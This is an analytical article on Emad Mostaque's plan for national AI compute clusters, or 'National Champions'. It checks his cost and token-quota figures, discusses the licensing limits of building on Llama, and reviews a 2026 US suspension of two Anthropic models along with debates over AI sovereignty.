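Since leaving Stability, Mostaque has planned for countries to run the computers themselves. He described three tiers of machine in a December 2024 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. At the time, Intelligent Internet had about 26 staff and had not yet held a proper funding round.

The smallest machines are phones and laptops with about 16 gigabytes of memory, which would run people's personal assistants. Mostaque estimated that a model as good as the original GPT-4 could run offline anywhere for about $50. Hospitals, banks and similar organisations would have 128 to 256 H100s, enough to fine-tune a model on their own data. A national node would have thousands, though he allowed for ten times more or fewer. A country could start with a few hundred.

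The phone models may be weaker than he suggested. Models for phones typically have around 8 billion weights. Meta (2024) reported that its Llama 3.1 model of that size scored 30.4% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science on which guessing would score about 25%. A model this size could still help a child with a textbook chapter, which is closer to what Mostaque wants from it.

The hospital tier looks expensive. At the price Mostaque gave, about $20,000 per H100 per year, 128 H100s would cost $2.6 million a year. He also said the fastest cluster in South Africa had only 50 to 100. Most hospitals would do better to rent chips for the few weeks that fine-tuning takes, or to use the national node.

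### From nodes to National Champions

In *Intelligent Internet Whitepaper*, Mostaque calls the operator of a national cluster a National Champion. Besides serving its country, each Champion would help validate a shared ledger that records payments and identifies approved datasets and models. The network would launch with twelve Champions and eventually have at least one per nation.

Each Champion would have to give every citizen a free daily quota of tokens. Each citizen would have one account and a personal AI agent. They could get more tokens by proving they are a unique person or by lending the network their device's computing power. They could also connect their agent to a commercial model they pay for themselves.

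The network would issue Foundation Coins, Mostaque's planned digital currency, when a Champion did useful work, such as answering questions or cleaning data, and enough of the other Champions approved it. It would issue no more than 21 million coins in total. Each country could set its own rules on tax, privacy and where data is stored. It would also have its own currency for local fees, called Culture Credits, which it would have to back with a reserve of Foundation Coins. If the reserve fell too low, the country would have to raise fees, borrow or issue fewer Culture Credits.

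This timetable favours the founders. Mostaque expects the network to issue 99% of the coins in about twelve years, which on his schedule means roughly half in the first two years. But his plan reaches one Champion per nation only in the last of its five phases, so a poor country that joined late might have to buy its reserve from the countries and companies that joined first.

A Champion would lose part of its deposit, and its licence, if it approved conflicting versions of the ledger, missed too many votes or submitted substandard work. Failing to deliver the daily quota is not on this list, although a shortfall might count as substandard work. After a Champion lost its licence, the network would choose a replacement by open tender, judging bidders on their deposit, technical readiness and expected reliability. None of these criteria requires the new operator to come from the country it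 serves, so a foreign company could run a nation's AI.

One person could also get around the quota by opening many basic accounts, since these wouldn't require proof of identity. Mostaque answers that mass-created accounts would stay at the basic limit, but someone with a thousand accounts would still get a thousand people's basic share. Preventing this would probably require making the identity check compulsory, and he wants it to be optional.

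Mostaque leaves several important numbers unset, including the sizes of the daily quota and the deposit, the share of the deposit that a failing Champion would lose, and the reserve behind each local currency. He gives no dates for his phases, which run from published code and a test network to the full system. When he spoke to Issa in July 2026, he still presented national champions as a proposal.

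### Checking the costs

Mostaque said 1,000 H100 chips, the number he gave for the Chan Zuckerberg biomedical cluster, would cost about $20 million a year. This works out at $2.28 per chip per hour. At that rate, his estimate of $100,000 to $200,000 for an Arabic version of Llama would pay for about two weeks on 128 to 256 chips. The figures are consistent, but the Arabic estimate covers only computing. Meta does not list Arabic among the eight languages Llama 3.1 supports and makes developers who add a language responsible for its safe use, so a country would also have to pay for testing.

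His figure for the base model is less accurate. He said the largest version of Llama took about 20 million H100 hours, then gave $40 million as the cost of the version with 70 billion weights. He seems to have confused two models. Meta reports 6.4 million hours for Llama 3 70B and 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B.

| Item | Mostaque's estimate | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s for a year | $20 million | $2.28 per chip per hour |
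| Arabic version of Llama | $100,000 to $200,000 | About two weeks on 128 to 256 H100s |
| Training Llama 3 70B | $40 million | About $13 million at his rate of $2 an hour |
| Training Llama 3.1 405B | None | About $62 million at the same rate |

Mostaque therefore overestimated the cost of the 70-billion-weight model about threefold, and the lower actual cost helps his case. Labenz assumed that a country with a few thousand H100s could not train a base model from scratch, and Mostaque did not correct him. But by Meta's figures, 3,000 H100s could train a model like Llama 3 70B in about three months, if the country's engineers were as efficient as Meta's. The node could not serve the public during training.

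The total number of chips is not an obstacle either. A thousand H100s for each of the UN's 193 member states would be 193,000 chips, just over half the 350,000 that Mostaque said Meta was acquiring. The 193,000 chips would cost about $3.9 billion a year.

### One country's daily quota

Mostaque has not said how large the quota would be, but we can estimate what a node could supply. The number of tokens available per person each day equals the number of chips, times the tokens each chip produces per second, times the 86,400 seconds in a day, divided by the population, which in Malawi is a little over 20 million.

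LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) gives a realistic speed. Its engineers ran DeepSeek, a large Chinese model with open weights, on 96 H100s, and each group of eight chips wrote 22,300 tokens a second, or about 2,800 per chip. Benchmark results from NVIDIA for Llama 2 70B imply a similar speed. For a node with 1,000 chips, the sum is:

1,000 × 2,800 × 86,400 ÷ 20,000,000 ≈ 12,100 tokens per person per day

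That is about 9,000 words of English, but probably fewer in Chichewa, because models tend to split words in less common languages into more pieces. The calculation also leaves out the work of reading people's questions. The LMSYS engineers used separate chips for this, each of which read about 6,500 tokens a second. If every 500-token answer needed a 2,000-token prompt, such as one that included a page of a textbook, nearly two-thirds of the chips would be needed for reading. Each Malawian could then get about nine answers a day.

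The number would be lower at busy times, since people ask more questions in the afternoon than at 3 a.m. A node can serve more people if each waits longer for a reply. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* measures this trade-off. Newer chips would help more. NVIDIA says its B200 produces up to four times as many tokens per second as an H100.

Even so, nine answers a day for about $1 per person per year would be a good deal if the answers were reliable and people had devices to ask on. That much computing would be far too little for agents that work on a task for hours, which can use far more tokens than a conversation.

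But a country might be able to buy the same service for less. At full capacity, a node would cost about 10 cents per million tokens read and 23 cents per million written, and more if its chips sat idle at night. Mostaque told Labenz that Google was charging 7 cents per million tokens for a very good small model. The models are not equivalent, but the comparison suggests that a country would build a node mainly for control, and might pay extra for that control.

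### The reliance on Llama

Mostaque's cheapest route to a national model starts from Llama, which does not meet his own requirement for open data. When Labenz asked about this, Mostaque said Llama was "fantastic" but not suitable for regulated industries, and that someone needed to build base models with open data and release them under the MIT licence. He did not expect Meta or Alibaba to do so, because they were not trying to build public infrastructure. He imagined a child's own open model acting as a "regulator" that could call on a service based on Llama. That service could in turn call on OpenAI or Google.

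This answer is coherent, but it means $200,000 is not the full price of a model for a hospital or school. Somebody must first pay for an open base model. At Mostaque's rate, the computing alone would cost $13 million to $62 million for a model like one of Meta's, or about $1 million to $5 million each if twelve countries shared it. Countries could afford that, but they would have to agree to pay for something that any of them could use for free. They might also have to pay repeatedly. Mostaque told Labenz that a good enough model never needs to be trained again, but in the white paper he requires operators to refresh their registered datasets and models at least once a year.

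Meta's licence is a problem even for less sensitive uses. Anyone who distributes an adapted version of Llama 3 must pass on Meta's terms, so a country could not release its version under the MIT licence as Mostaque intends. The terms also forbid using the model to operate critical infrastructure. If a user breaks them, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. Meta might struggle to enforce this against a foreign government, but a ministry's lawyers would have to consider the risk.

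Llama could also influence the open datasets. To guard against poisoned data, Mostaque wants AI models to check all the data for consistency and rewrite parts of it, and he mentioned Llama as a model that could do this. Any hidden bias in Llama could then pass into text that outsiders would be told was clean.

Not all the datasets would be open. Mostaque's white paper allows sensitive data to stay encrypted, with only a digital fingerprint on the ledger. AI agents would check the data for duplicates and for overlap with standard tests. Encryption would protect patients' records, but it would also prevent outsiders from reading a medical model's training data, and Mostaque thinks medicine is one of the fields where they most need to read it.

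### Whether 2024's models were good enough

Mostaque's modest budgets depend on his view that the models of December 2024 were "good enough, full stop" for health and education. He guessed that a vastly larger model might be only 5% more intelligent. Meta's results partly support this. Llama 3.1 405B took more than four times as much computing as the 70-billion-weight version, but on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 88.6% against the smaller model's 86.0%. The gap was wider on the harder GPQA test, at 50.7% against 41.7%.

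Later models have improved by much more than 5%. By June 2026, the US government considered two of Anthropic's models so capable that it restricted them on national security grounds, mainly because of worries about hacking. This matters for Mostaque's plan because a hospital can use an old model to explain a diagnosis as long as the explanation remains correct, but cannot rely on that model to protect its records from attackers who have a newer one.

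Mostaque argued that a health service should choose a robust, predictable model over an unproven frontier model. That is sensible while the difference in performance is small. If a newer model caught many more cancers, a health minister would find it hard to defend keeping the old one.

Falling costs help Mostaque's case, since the same budget buys more computing each year. A country can also replace its base model when a better open one appears. His claim is strongest for jobs that do not change much, such as teaching a seven-year-old to read, and weakest where a country's needs depend on what everyone else's AI can do.

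### The June 2026 cut-off

The US government's restrictions on two Anthropic models are the best evidence for Mostaque's warning about foreign suppliers. The models were Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered to a select group of users, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards for general use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received the order on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

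The government feared that people could get round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The order was a letter to one company. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this was the first time the US government had applied export controls to AI models and access to them.

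Americans regained access first. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos, then lifted the remaining controls about a week later, on 30 June. The controls had lasted 18 days, as Mostaque told Issa. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

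The interruption was short, however, and affected only two models. A national node would have kept working, but it would not have replaced Fable for anyone who needed a model that capable. Under Mostaque's design, citizens whose agents called on Fable would have lost that part of the service.

### The dependence that would remain

A country with a national node would still depend on foreign chips. An American company designs the H100 and a Taiwanese company makes it, and the United States could restrict chips as well as models. But owning chips protects a country from losing access suddenly. Anthropic's customers lost Fable within hours, while a government that owned its H100s could keep using them for years after the last delivery. A government that rented them from a foreign cloud company would not have this protection.

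Brookings' researchers concluded that controlling every layer of AI, from minerals and energy to chips and applications, is "structurally infeasible" for almost any country. In their ranking, even the European Union does not lead in computing hardware. They warned that national systems could waste public money, perform worse than foreign ones and help authoritarian governments. They recommended "managed interdependence", in which a country works out what it depends on at each layer, finds several suppliers and uses common standards so that it can switch between them. Brookings' donors include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would lose business if countries built their own systems, though Brookings says donations do not influence its findings.

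Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, reached a similar conclusion in an interview for *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026). Cohere sells models that governments can run on their own machines and that it cannot switch off remotely. Gomez said the Mythos cut-off had "woken everyone up" and that each country needed an "infrastructure champion", which is close to Mostaque's view. But he did not think every country could have every layer of AI at home, and he wanted democracies to pool their money behind a few companies. "If we try to spread our resources, it just won't work," he said. The article also cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China together have 90% of the world's computing power.

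Mostaque's plan also stops short of complete self-sufficiency. Countries would share a base model, and neighbouring Champions could help one another meet their quotas. This is fairly close to what Brookings recommends, except that every country would depend on the same network. The network's members and their AI agents would set its rules, and it could take away a country's licence. Mostaque also requires each Champion to have a fast, direct connection to every other Champion over three separate physical routes. Twelve Champions would need 66 such connections. If every UN member had a Champion, they would need more than 18,500. Every land cable out of a landlocked country like Malawi would have to pass through a neighbour's territory.

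A country that fell out with the network could leave and keep running its open models, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers could not keep running Fable. Getting its money out might be harder, because the network would hold its deposit until any disputes over its work were settled, and the coins backing its currency would be worth only what other people would pay for them.
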